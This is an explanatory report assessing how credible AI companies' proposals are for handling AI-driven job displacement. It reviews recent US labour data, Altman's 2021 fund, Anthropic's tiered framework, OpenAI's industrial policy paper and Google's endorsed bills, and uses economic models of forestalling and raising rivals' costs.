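# How credible are AI companies' proposals for managing the economic disruption they cause?

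## What does it mean for a company's proposal to be credible?

AI companies are the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Their products can do many tasks that people are paid to do. Some of these companies have warned that this will cause displacement, meaning that people will lose work or pay because AI does those tasks instead. They have also proposed remedies, such as larger unemployment benefits, taxes on AI, and public ownership of shares in AI companies.

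Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given some of the starkest warnings. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a Brookings Institution report, describes an essay from early 2026 in which he foresaw the disruption of "most existing jobs", beginning within a few years. Anthropic (2026) was more guarded in the economic policy framework it published in June, writing that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor" and that some displacement may be intrinsic to the technology, though it could not say how much. In September the company outlined three possible levels of disruption to the US job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) took its headline figure from that exercise, where it is a possibility over four years rather than a forecast.

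### What the labour market shows so far

US unemployment was low in November 2026, at 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the rate fell because people left the labour force, about 178,000 that month and a million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, though analysts had expected them to add 90,000. Hourly pay rose 3% over twelve months while prices rose 3.7%. Economists disagreed about what the release showed. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described an economy in which employers neither hire nor fire much.

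The clearest sign of trouble is in office work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The report put white-collar employment 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. Most of the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than dismissing workers. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% lower than usual, while it barely changed in the economy at large.

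How much of this is AI's doing is another matter. The report itself lists higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring as possible causes. Timing gives a further reason for caution. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates the peak of employment in the core office industries to November 2022, the month in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few employers can have cut staff on account of a chatbot in the month it appeared, so something else must have started the decline, even if AI has since prolonged it. (It is also worth knowing that RAISE US has Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and Amazon among its anchor partners. That does little to discredit the count of jobs, which anyone can check against official figures. Attributing the gap to AI takes more judgment.)

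A study from the investment firm Apollo, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), reached a different conclusion. Edlich and Slok matched records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's model, to 321 occupations and compared how pay and employment changed after 2023 in occupations with heavy AI use and in the others. They found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the heavy-use occupations, mostly among the lowest earners, with no significant effect among the highest. If that is right, AI has so far hurt pay more than jobs, and it has hurt service workers at least as much as the office professionals who dominate the public discussion. However, the data end in 2025, and AI has improved a lot since.

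The share of US income that goes to workers is at a record low. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the share differently and gets a higher figure, which is also falling. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives the Bureau's figure as 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest since 1947. But that figure was 63.9% in early 2000, and the decline began two decades before language models could have caused it. Pay can also rise while workers' share falls, if profits rise faster.

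These figures are consistent with AI having begun to hold down office hiring and some wages, but they do not establish it, and Brookings found no consensus on AI's effects on jobs so far. Nothing in the figures resembles the mass displacement described in the warnings. The companies are therefore proposing remedies for a harm that lies mostly in the future, and judging their proposals means judging what the companies will do under conditions that do not yet exist.

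### Sincere, binding and sound

People who call a corporate proposal "credible" can mean any of three things.

People who call a proposal credible may mean that it is sincere, and that the company wants the policy enacted, not just a good reputation for proposing it. Sincerity is harder to define for a company than for a person, because executives, investors and lobbyists can want different things. A workable definition is that the company would enact the policy if it had the power to decide.

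People who call a company's proposal credible may mean that it is binding, so that either the company will do what it says or someone can make it. When the proposal is about what government should do, the company cannot bind itself to the outcome, because it does not pass laws. It can bind itself only to its own part, such as paying, reporting data, or supporting a bill once one is introduced.

Or they may mean that it is sound, in that the policy would work if a government adopted it.

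Whether a company means what it proposes is a separate question from whether the proposal binds it. Brookings recalls that nearly a decade ago Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, suggested a "robot tax" to slow automation and pay for retraining. There is no obvious reason to doubt that Gates meant it, but his suggestion bound nobody and left Microsoft free to automate whatever it liked. Suppose instead that a company needs a regulator's approval for a merger and signs a legal order to fund retraining for the staff it will dismiss. Its managers may think the retraining is a waste of money, but a court will make the company pay for it anyway. The dismissed staff would be better off with that order than with a sincere suggestion like Gates's, provided the retraining is any good.

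That proviso is the question of soundness, which neither goodwill nor a court order can settle. One measure that Anthropic recommends is wage insurance, under which government tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The company is candid about the evidence. US research suggests that the scheme gets people back to work and recovers its cost through lower unemployment payments and higher tax receipts, but studies in Canada and Germany are less encouraging. Whether wage insurance would help displaced American workers depends on which of those results carries over.

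### From proposal to transfer

An outsider can check how far a statement binds a company more easily than whether it is sincere or sound, because that depends mostly on the statement's form. Sincerity is hard to observe, and judging soundness is a job for economists. The table shows how an imaginary company might express one idea, giving the public a stake in AI companies, in progressively more binding ways.

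| Form | What the company says or does | If it changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal | "Government should set up a fund that owns AI companies' shares." | It has broken no promise, because it made none. |
| Conditional promise | "We will contribute shares if our rivals must do the same." | It can dispute whether the condition has come about. |
| Pledge | "We will give 1% of our shares." | It suffers embarrassment, and legal consequences only if it has signed something enforceable. |
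| Completed legal transfer | The fund owns the shares. | It cannot take them back. |

Most of what the companies have published belongs in the first row. For instance, Anthropic proposes investment accounts for every American and says policymakers should widen the ways of funding them, "including with equity in AI companies". This is a recommendation about what the law should allow, and it does not commit Anthropic to contribute any shares.

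In the same framework, Anthropic says it "would support" government rules on individual firms to manage the pace of displacement if disruption outruns the economy's ability to adapt, at a level it associates with unemployment of about 10%. The rules must apply to every firm, it says, because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to those that do not. An AI developer makes a real concession when it accepts in writing that government might have to slow the use of its product. But the condition is remote. The US labour force is roughly 170 million, so a 10% rate would mean about 17 million people out of work, against some 7 million now. Even if AI caused the whole white-collar gap of 1.5 million and all of those people were looking for a job, unemployment would be a little under 5%. People who give up looking do not count as unemployed, which is why the rate fell in November. Anthropic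 recognises the weakness of the measure and urges governments to watch participation, wages and labour's share as well, but it does not say what level of any of these would lead it to support slowing displacement.

Pledges of money are often firmer, but the language around them tends to blur the difference between the last two rows of the table. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reported that RAISE US started with more than $500 million to deploy. In announcing the launch, the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) described AI companies, employers and philanthropies as "committing capital at scale". Committing capital can mean paying it or promising it. How bound a donor is depends on how much the recipient has already received and what would happen if the donor never paid the rest.

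Once a company has completed a transfer, it can no longer reconsider whether to give, but the terms are still worth checking. For example, the company can give away shares that carry no votes, or choose the trustees who will hold them.

### Proposals as political activity

A company that publishes a plan for government is taking part in politics, which management scholars have studied firms doing for decades. *Corporate Political Activity*, a review by Amy Hillman, Gerald Keim and Douglas Schuler (2004), defines the term as firms' attempts to shape government policy in ways favourable to themselves. This includes lobbying and campaign money, as well as supplying officials with information through policy papers and funded research. An AI company's economic framework therefore counts as corporate political activity, whether or not its authors are public-spirited.

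A firm can gain legitimacy this way, meaning the public's sense that it should be allowed to carry on. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms of its society. Suchman stressed that it is a perception, so a firm can break those norms and keep its legitimacy if nobody notices. Presumably a firm can also behave well and get no credit. AI companies have reason to worry about their legitimacy, because Brookings averaged several polls and found that about three-quarters of American adults fear that AI will lead to job losses.

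Regulatory positioning, a narrower aim, means taking a public stance to shape which rules government makes, when it makes them, and whom they apply to. In its conditional promise, Anthropic favours rules that manage the pace of displacement, introduced at about 10% unemployment and binding every competitor equally. A company protecting its market share might well ask for such rules, but so might one that sincerely wanted to slow down and could not do so alone. The wording of the promise is not enough to tell which motive is behind it.

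### Why motive matters even though it refutes nothing

A company's stake in a proposal is not enough reason to dismiss it. Whether longer unemployment benefits keep families solvent in a slump does not depend on who proposes them. Trade unions, hospitals and universities also lobby for policies that suit them, and some of those policies are good. A firm's interest can coincide with the public's. An AI company, for example, has commercial reasons to prefer a country in which displaced workers can pay their rent.

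A company's motives matter because lawmakers cannot both check every claim about AI themselves and enforce whatever they enact. The companies know far more than any government about what the next models will do and how customers use the current ones. Even independent research relies on the companies. Edlich and Slok based their wage study on usage records that Anthropic chose to publish. Until reporting requirements exist, the public sees what the companies decide to release. Anthropic concedes that one company's data "cannot tell the whole story" and asks for such requirements on AI developers, including itself.

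A company can mislead without lying if it describes the remedies it prefers and omits others. Anthropic concentrates on supporting people financially, which it calls the more tractable problem, though it says society should keep looking for ways to maintain full employment. In an essay that Irwin and Brown describe, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues for keeping everyone in work before relying on cash to make up for lost jobs. He would do this partly by using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Anthropic may be right about what is tractable, but cash support also does not limit the sale of AI, so legislators who start from a company's proposals should compare them with proposals from others.

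A proposal's credibility also depends on whether the company will keep supporting it. A safety net for displaced workers would take years to legislate and would need defending in every budget afterwards. A company's reasons for backing it are the best available guide to how long that backing will last. A company that supports a tax on AI because it fears a harsher law has reason to keep supporting the tax only while the harsher law remains a threat. Lawmakers who design a programme that relies on a company to provide data or shares in the future need to know why the company offered them, or else require them by law so that the company's reasons no longer matter.

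## What have the AI companies asked governments to do?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long list of ideas for government. Google has endorsed bills already before Congress, and Microsoft has mostly advised people not to panic. Some of the ideas on these lists go back to a 2021 essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

### Altman's tax on companies and land

Altman published "Moore's Law for Everything" in March 2021, twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Moore's law is the observation that computer chips doubled in power for the same price about every two years. Altman (2021) expected AI to make housing, education and most other things cheaper in the same way, because it would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. He expected people who lived on wages to become poorer relative to people who owned companies and land. He thought income taxes would do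 little to correct that, so he proposed taxing companies and land directly.

Under Altman's proposed American Equity Fund, every company above a certain valuation would hand over shares worth 2.5% of its market value each year. Landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and the money to every citizen over 18. Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits or move them abroad. He also wanted citizens to gain whenever the companies did.

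Altman put the payout at about $13,500 a year for each adult. US companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double within a decade, to a total of $160 trillion, and that the tax would reduce their value by 15%, to $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or roughly $13,600 for each of 250 million adults.

That figure assumes the full rate applies after ten years. But Altman also suggested phasing the tax in, with the full rate starting only once the economy had grown by 50%, which he said had most recently taken 13 years. To reach 50% in ten years, the economy would have to grow by about 4% a year. Altman saw no conflict because he expected AI to bring much faster growth. He acknowledged that companies might pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it, or stay private to avoid the tax. He also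 wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the rate, so that people could not keep voting themselves more money.

Altman called the plan a "conversation starter", but it would have cost a company like OpenAI a lot. CFO Dive reported in spring 2026 that investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion. At the full rate it would owe about $21 billion in shares in a single year, and after ten years of such payments its original shareholders would own about 78% of it. (Altman thanked Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark for reading drafts. Both helped to found Anthropic that year, so people at the two companies have been discussing this sort of plan for a long time.)

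### Anthropic's nine ideas

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) collects nine groups of ideas, mostly from outside economists and policy researchers, and sorts them by how badly AI might disrupt work. The company warned that the ideas "don't necessarily represent Anthropic's own policy positions".

Four of the nine were for nearly any future:

- grants for employers who create trainee positions, which researchers at the think tank American Compass put at $10,000 a year;
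- tax changes to let businesses deduct the cost of training as quickly as they can deduct the cost of an AI system;
- closing loopholes that let large businesses avoid tax by organising as partnerships or shifting profits abroad;
- faster permits for data centres, power stations and transmission lines.

Anthropic endorsed only the last of these, permitting reform, which it said it had "consistently advocated". Faster permits would also help it build the data centres it needs.

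If AI caused measurable job losses and pay cuts, government might create a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, for workers displaced by AI. The researchers Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning suggested starting at around $700 million a year. That would provide $7,000 each for 100,000 people, so the plan is for the early stages of displacement. They suggested that the budget grow with the number of displaced workers, and that a tax on the AI revenue of very large firms could fund the increase.

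The same group of ideas included a token levy, a tax on AI use measured in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood think this might work well as long as people do most of the consuming. If AI systems one day use much of the economy's output themselves, a tax on sales to people would miss that part, and taxing computing hardware might be better. Korinek and Lockwood accept that a hardware tax would distort investment. Anthropic wrote that taxes of this kind "deserve serious study", even though they would reduce its own revenue and profit.

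For the fastest and most damaging changes, the company listed a value-added tax (which every G7 country except the United States has), a low annual tax on businesses' wealth, and public wealth funds, which are government-run investment funds that would hold stakes in AI and pass the returns to citizens.

Anthropic raised the idea of taxing AI but did not ask for such a tax. The company said that none of its nine ideas was a definitive recommendation.

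### OpenAI's industrial policy

OpenAI released *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper, on 6 April 2026. It covers far more ground than Altman's essay but is less exact. OpenAI described the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", invited comments, and offered small research grants to people who wanted to develop them.

The best-known idea is a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI produces. It would invest in both AI companies and the wider set of firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not say where the money would come from, only that government and the companies should decide together "how to best seed the Fund". Altman had already suggested a yearly 2.5% tax payable in shares, as Gardels points out in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, but OpenAI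 did not include it in the proposal.

Some press accounts made the proposal sound firmer than it was. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* described a fund "seeded in part by AI companies", comparable to the one that pays Alaskans a dividend from oil. OpenAI's wording allows for such funding from AI companies but does not commit them to it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, OpenAI has proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its shares to start a fund, an idea it had reportedly been discussing with White House officials for more than a year. That would be a gift negotiated with the White House, whereas Altman originally proposed an annual tax on every large company.

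The idea had unlikely supporters by the summer. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss public ownership of shares in AI companies. President Trump was planning to talk to AI executives about "giving back" to the public.

OpenAI suggested relying less on taxing work and more on taxing capital. It wrote that "Policymakers could rebalance the tax base" (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*), and its options were higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", on corporate income or on sustained returns from AI, along with "taxes related to automated labor". These taxes would work quite differently. A capital gains tax falls due when an investor sells shares at a profit, while a tax on automated labour might charge an employer for replacing staff with software.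 OpenAI gave no rates and did not define automated labour. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a hostile commentary published the same day, emphasises the word "could" and complains that OpenAI never says what it would itself pay.

OpenAI's proposals on work are more concrete. It wants incentives for employers and unions to try a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, while maintaining output and service. If a trial succeeded, the saved hours would become a permanently shorter week or paid leave. As SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, OpenAI also wants incentives for firms to keep and retrain their workers, modelled on existing research and development tax credits. Workers would have a formal way to collaborate with management on how their employer uses AI. Those who lost their jobs could get small grants to start businesses, or training for work in childcare, elder care, education and health. People would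 keep their pensions and health cover when they changed jobs.

OpenAI also proposed that the safety net expand automatically. Government would choose measures of displacement and set limits in advance. If the measures passed those limits, a package of temporary benefits would start without a new law, so displaced workers would not have to wait months while Congress argued about whether there was an emergency. But OpenAI proposed neither the measures nor the limits, and if government set the limits too high, the benefits would never start.

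Two other requests have less to do with displaced workers. OpenAI wants government to treat access to AI as a foundation of economic life, like literacy or electricity. It also wants public money and federal powers to speed up construction of the electricity grid, using investment credits, subsidies or equity stakes. Data centres should cover their own energy costs, according to the summary of OpenAI's proposals in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* accepts that there is a reasonable case for expanding the grid with public help, but says that here OpenAI's proposals become indistinguishable from its business interests. That seems right, because OpenAI would want more customers and more electricity even if AI displaced nobody.

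### Anthropic's three tiers

Two months later, in June, Anthropic released a framework that sorts its proposals into three tiers by the national unemployment rate: about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks. The company based its recommendations on AI that already exists or will arrive within about a year, and said it expected to revise them.

Some measures come before any of the tiers. Anthropic wants more money for the government's statistical agencies and a small new unit to track AI's effects on each sector of the economy. It also wants states to modernise the computer systems that pay unemployment benefits. During the pandemic, many of these systems could not handle the number of claims, and states took months to pay out emergency extensions. A larger benefit is not much help if the state cannot pay it on time. These measures would be useful whatever AI does to jobs.

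In **Tier 1**, the headline labour market figures look normal while AI steadily reduces the value of skills that people spent years acquiring. Unemployment was 4.3% when Anthropic published, according to Fortune (2026), and it has fallen since. But Anthropic does not want government to wait for unemployment to reach 5%, because it thinks the Tier 1 measures make sense in any scenario.

The main recommendation in Tier 1 is to expand the investment accounts that the federal government has begun to open for children at birth. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. Holders could withdraw money to retrain or relocate. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, and Anthropic would also let them hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic acknowledges that this would not help anyone who loses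 a job soon, because an account needs years to grow, and argues for starting early for the same reason.

Besides the wage insurance discussed earlier, Tier 1 includes tax credits for firms that, when they adopt AI, move workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. Anthropic warns that such credits can attract fraud and keep unproductive firms in business. It recommends grants for training tied to particular employers and sectors, which has a better record than traditional government retraining. It also recommends federal money for states that make licensed occupations easier to enter. Finally, it recommends better job-matching services, although it reports that these have had only modest effects in studies.

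**Tier 2**, at about 10% unemployment, is mainly about unemployment insurance. Since 1970 the US has had a programme that extends benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but it can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and the same in every state. It cites research from the 2008 recession and the pandemic that found longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending.

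Under the full Tier 2 package, a paralegal who lost her job to AI would draw unemployment insurance for longer than usual. If the government decided that legal services were in acute difficulty, she might also get help with retraining or moving house. Once her insurance ran out, she would receive monthly payments to cover food, housing and health care, with higher payments if she went into a field short of workers, such as elder care. A graduate who had never had a job could also get the monthly payments after searching for work for long enough.

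Anthropic's conditional support for rules on the pace of displacement also takes effect at this level, though the company states it in the introduction rather than in the list of Tier 2 measures. Anthropic reasons from economic theory that it may be better to introduce a technology more slowly if it harms many people and government can compensate them only imperfectly.

It is unclear how this would work. Anthropic refers to "regulations and incentives at the firm level", which could mean limits on lay-offs, a charge for each job cut, or something else. It is also unclear whether the rules would bind the developers who sell AI, the employers who use it, or both. On the web page that introduces the framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company mentions "incentivizing firms to manage displacement gradually" but not regulation. Anthropic may simply have shortened the proposal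 there, since it says on the same page that voluntary action cannot replace a government response. Still, the framework is compatible with policies as different as a tax credit for gradual lay-offs and a legal limit on lay-offs.

**Tier 3** has no numerical threshold. It begins when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks", so the threshold depends on which peak Anthropic means. The official monthly rate reached almost 15% in April 2020, while estimates for the worst of the Great Depression are around 25%. In today's labour force, those rates would mean about 25 million and 42 million people out of work. Anthropic also refers to unemployment levels "never before sustained", which might suggest a lower threshold, because the 2020 peak was brief.

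Here Anthropic would extend some measures and is undecided about others. It would lengthen unemployment benefits further, make wage insurance more generous and open the monthly payments to more people. Over time, it would move benefits towards a common minimum, arguing that payments based on past earnings are harder to justify when people have been out of work for years. It would also spend public money on jobs that people may continue to do better than AI, such as teaching and care.

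Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" on new taxes and new ways of sharing wealth, but it lists some options. Revenue could come from a higher capital gains tax, broad taxes on consumption, levies on AI use (measured by tokens, computing power or revenue) and taxes on the digital sector. The money could fund a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, or much larger investment accounts. Government might also set up a public wealth fund, or arrange for workers to own part of the AI companies.

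The case for new taxes is that government taxes work more heavily than capital. Suppose, using invented rates, that it takes 30% of workers' income and 15% of capital owners' income, and that each group earns half the country's income. Government then collects $22.50 of every $100. Now suppose AI makes the economy 50% larger, but workers' share of income falls to 30%. Government collects $29.25 of $150. It has more money than before, but its share of the economy has fallen from 22.5% to 19.5% at a time when many more people need support.

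Anthropic now reserves taxes on AI for more severe disruption than it did in 2025. Token levies were among the October list's ideas for moderate disruption, but in the June framework they are candidates for a level of unemployment that the country may never have seen. Shares in AI companies moved the other way, from the most extreme scenario in 2025 to Tier 1 in 2026, although the accounts would only be allowed to hold them and companies would not have to hand them over. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2025 list mostly recorded other people's ideas and the two documents define their scenarios differently. Still, describing Anthropic as favouring a token tax is incomplete without saying when it thinks the tax might apply.

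Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" under any tax and willing to help fund the responses it recommends. It does not specify what a fair share would be. The $350 million it announced with the framework is for research and fellowships.

### Amodei on taxing AI companies

Dario Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), alongside the framework. He expects that a significant part of the workforce will need long-term income support if displacement is large and permanently reduces the demand for labour. A basic income, he writes, "could be financed through taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax". He does not say which companies are relevant. They might be the handful that develop AI, or every firm that saves money by using it.

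Here too, journalists reported a stronger proposal than the one Amodei made. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) opened by saying he had "called on governments to tax AI companies", and gave the condition further down. The headline's word "floats" is closer to what he did.

Amodei is more definite about measures to preserve jobs. He says society should "readily accept" the costs and inefficiencies of wage insurance, retention credits and similar schemes, because AI's productivity gains will probably make up for them. That goes a little further than the framework, where Anthropic dwells on how such schemes can go wrong.

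Amodei is far more definite about safety. In the same essay, he argues that government should require independent testing of the most powerful models and should be able to block their release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He would limit this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI research that speeds up those dangers. The government therefore could not block a model because it was about to put a million accountants out of work. For job losses, Anthropic instead proposes the Tier 2 rules, which would apply only if unemployment reached the Tier 2 level.

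Amodei has a respectable reason for treating the two subjects differently. He believes that the safety risks have already arrived, whereas permanent job loss is only "a decent possibility", and he warns against writing detailed laws before the shape of a problem is clear. But he also complains that Congress takes years to act while AI advances in months. If so, tax law would be slow too, and a new tax designed only after unemployment had passed its historical peak would arrive very late.

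### Google, Microsoft and the others

Google bases its requests on a milder forecast, that AI will "change far more jobs than it replaces". In *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition*, Wall lists 24 bills in Congress that the company endorses, including eight it added in June 2026. Six would improve information about AI's effects on work, for instance by creating a commission on the future economy. Eleven concern education and training, including apprenticeships and AI literacy. The other seven would encourage people and businesses to adopt AI, with an emphasis on tools that "empower rather than replace workers".

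Google's list is in one respect more precise than anything from OpenAI or Anthropic, because it names bills, whose text legislators can amend and vote on. It is also much less ambitious, since Wall does not ask for larger unemployment benefits, a tax on AI or public ownership of shares. Axios' *Inside Google's AI jobs push* (2026) noted that unions want stronger bargaining power and protections for workers, which Google's ideas may not provide. It also reported that Google was trying to define Washington's approach before policymakers did, which is roughly what regulatory positioning means.

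Microsoft has asked for even less. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote an essay in June 2026 after students booed mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s president responds to the AI backlash with a 3,000-word essay* (2026) found no policy changes in it. Speaking to Axios a few days later, Smith warned against "ideas that are so grandiose that the chance of them being adopted is zero". He recalled social media companies that had asked for legislation and then opposed every bill in Congress because they never liked the details.

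Smith did not name OpenAI or Anthropic in that remark, but it is a fair warning about both. A company risks very little by proposing a basic income that Congress is certain to reject. A company that asks for nothing specific cannot be caught opposing its own idea, but it also gives legislators no proposal to consider.

It is less clear what the companies have added since the summer. Anthropic's September scenarios describe what might happen to jobs. Microsoft's posts from September and October cover subjects such as education, AI literacy and the spread of AI use around the world. It is also unclear whether Meta or xAI has published a comparable plan, so the table omits them, along with Microsoft.

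### The main proposals compared

| Proposal | Trigger | Named funding source | Endorsed or only listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021: yearly payments to every adult | Small payments soon; full rate after 50% economic growth | 2.5% a year of large companies' value, in shares, and of land value, in cash | Altman's own proposal, as a "conversation starter" |
| Anthropic, October 2025: aid for workers displaced by automation | Measurable job losses and pay cuts | About $700 million a year at first; perhaps a tax on large firms' AI revenue later | Listed |
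| Anthropic, October 2025: taxes on tokens or computing hardware | Measurable job losses and pay cuts | The taxes themselves | Listed, as deserving "serious study" |
| OpenAI, April 2026: public wealth fund | None | Left for policymakers and AI companies to settle | Offered for discussion |
| OpenAI, April 2026: higher taxes on capital, possible taxes on automated labour | None | The taxes themselves | Offered as something policymakers "could" do |
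| OpenAI, April 2026: automatic expansion of the safety net | Displacement above limits not yet set | None | Offered for discussion |
| Anthropic, June 2026: investment accounts for all | None; should start before disruption is visible | Several, including shares in AI companies | Endorsed |
| Anthropic, June 2026: longer unemployment insurance and monthly relief payments | About 10% unemployment | No dedicated source | Endorsed |
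| Anthropic, June 2026: rules on the pace of displacement | About 10% unemployment | Not specified | Conditional support |
| Anthropic, June 2026: basic income, public wealth fund, shares for workers | Unemployment above historical peaks | Possible taxes on capital gains, consumption, AI use or the digital sector | Listed as candidates |
| Amodei, June 2026: basic income | Large and permanent fall in demand for labour | Taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains | Raised as a possibility |
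| Wall, for Google, 2026: 24 bills on data, training and adoption | None | Depends on the bill | Endorsed |

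## Why would a company propose costs for itself?

Companies usually lobby against taxes and rules that would cost them money. Yet OpenAI has suggested taxes on automated labour, and Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share of whatever new taxes government chooses. Economists have asked a similar question about manufacturers that cut pollution more than the law requires. Innes and Sam (2008) list several explanations. A firm might want to stop environmental groups from lobbying for a tighter standard, or it might want a tighter standard because that would hurt its rivals more than itself. It might fear lawsuits or boycotts, or hope for fewer inspections. And some managers presumably dislike pollution. Any of these motives could lead to the same reduction, so measuring a firm's emissions may not reveal why it cut them.

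### Forestalling

Forestalling means offering a voluntary or mild measure so that a stricter law does not pass. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models it as a contest between firms and consumers. The firms move first and choose how far to restrain themselves. Consumers then decide whether to enter politics, which is expensive because they have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they enter, both sides lobby and government sets a standard; otherwise, consumers get only what the firms have volunteered.

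Suppose, for example, that a strict law on lay-offs would be worth $100 million to workers and would cost a company $90 million. Workers could certainly win the law with a campaign costing them $60 million. If the company does nothing, they campaign, for a net gain of $40 million. Now suppose the company first sets up a retraining fund that costs it $30 million and is worth $45 million to the workers. The law would replace the fund, so winning it would gain them only another $55 million, which is less than the campaign costs. They therefore don't campaign, and the company saves $60 million.

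The workers are slightly better off too, with $45 million instead of $40 million, because the company had to offer them at least as much as they would have had left after paying for a campaign. In ordinary models, a firm keeps competitors out of its market by making their prospects worse, but here the company deters its opponents by making them better off. Forestalling a law need not harm the people who wanted it, provided the company delivers what it offered and they judge the offer's value correctly.

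Suppose the company publishes a white paper instead of setting up a fund. The paper gives workers nothing by itself, but they see a 45% chance that it will lead to a law as good as the one they wanted. Waiting is worth $45 million to them and campaigning $40 million, so they wait. Once they stop organising, however, the company has less reason to push for its plan. If the chance of such a law then falls to 5%, the workers' prospects are worth $5 million, and they would have done better to campaign.

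The company could also deter the workers by making their campaign more expensive, without offering them anything. If it spent enough against sympathetic politicians to raise the cost of a campaign to $110 million, the workers would not pay that for a law worth $100 million. Generous proposals and hostile election spending can therefore serve the same purpose, so a company that does both is not necessarily inconsistent.

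If companies make proposals to forestall a harsher law, they should do so when that law has a real chance of passing and lose interest once the threat recedes. Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence for the first prediction. Firms released less toxic waste when membership of conservation groups grew, which the economists took as a sign that stricter regulation was more likely. However, members of conservation groups can also organise boycotts and bring lawsuits, so the finding also fits some of the other explanations on Innes and Sam's list. Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has already made a tax impossible. In that case the agreement did not stop the tax, although outsiders might think it did.

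Wanting to forestall a harsher law does not explain Altman's 2021 essay well, because it is hard to name one that he could have been trying to head off at the time. That motive better explains OpenAI's reported offer to donate between 1% and 5% of its shares. The annual tax Altman proposed in the essay would take that much within about two years and then continue, so a single gift would be a bargain if it made such a tax less likely.

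### Raising rivals' costs

Sometimes a company wants a strict law to pass. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, if the measure raises its smaller competitors' costs by enough. The competitors then produce less, which lets the dominant firm charge more or sell more. Unlike in a price war, the firm does not have to lose money while it waits for rivals to give up. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing. Another is an industry-wide wage agreement that hurt large firms relying on machinery less than small firms relying on labour.

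The strategy pays if the dominant firm can raise its price by more than its average cost has gone up, without losing sales. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the price can rise by

*m* ÷ (1 + *d* ÷ (*s* × *f*))

where *m* is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, meaning the cost of serving one more customer, and *s* is their share of the market. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy *d*% less and the small firms offer *f*% more.

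Suppose a rule adds $10 per customer to the small firms' costs and $2 to the dominant firm's. The small firms have half the market, *d* is 1 and *f* is 2. The price can then rise by $5, so the dominant firm makes an extra $3 per customer. If customers are more willing to go without the product, and *d* is 4, the price can rise by only $2 and the gain disappears. If the small firms had only a tenth of the market in the original example, the price could rise by only $1.67 and the dominant firm would lose money, so it has little reason to raise costs for rivals with such a small share.

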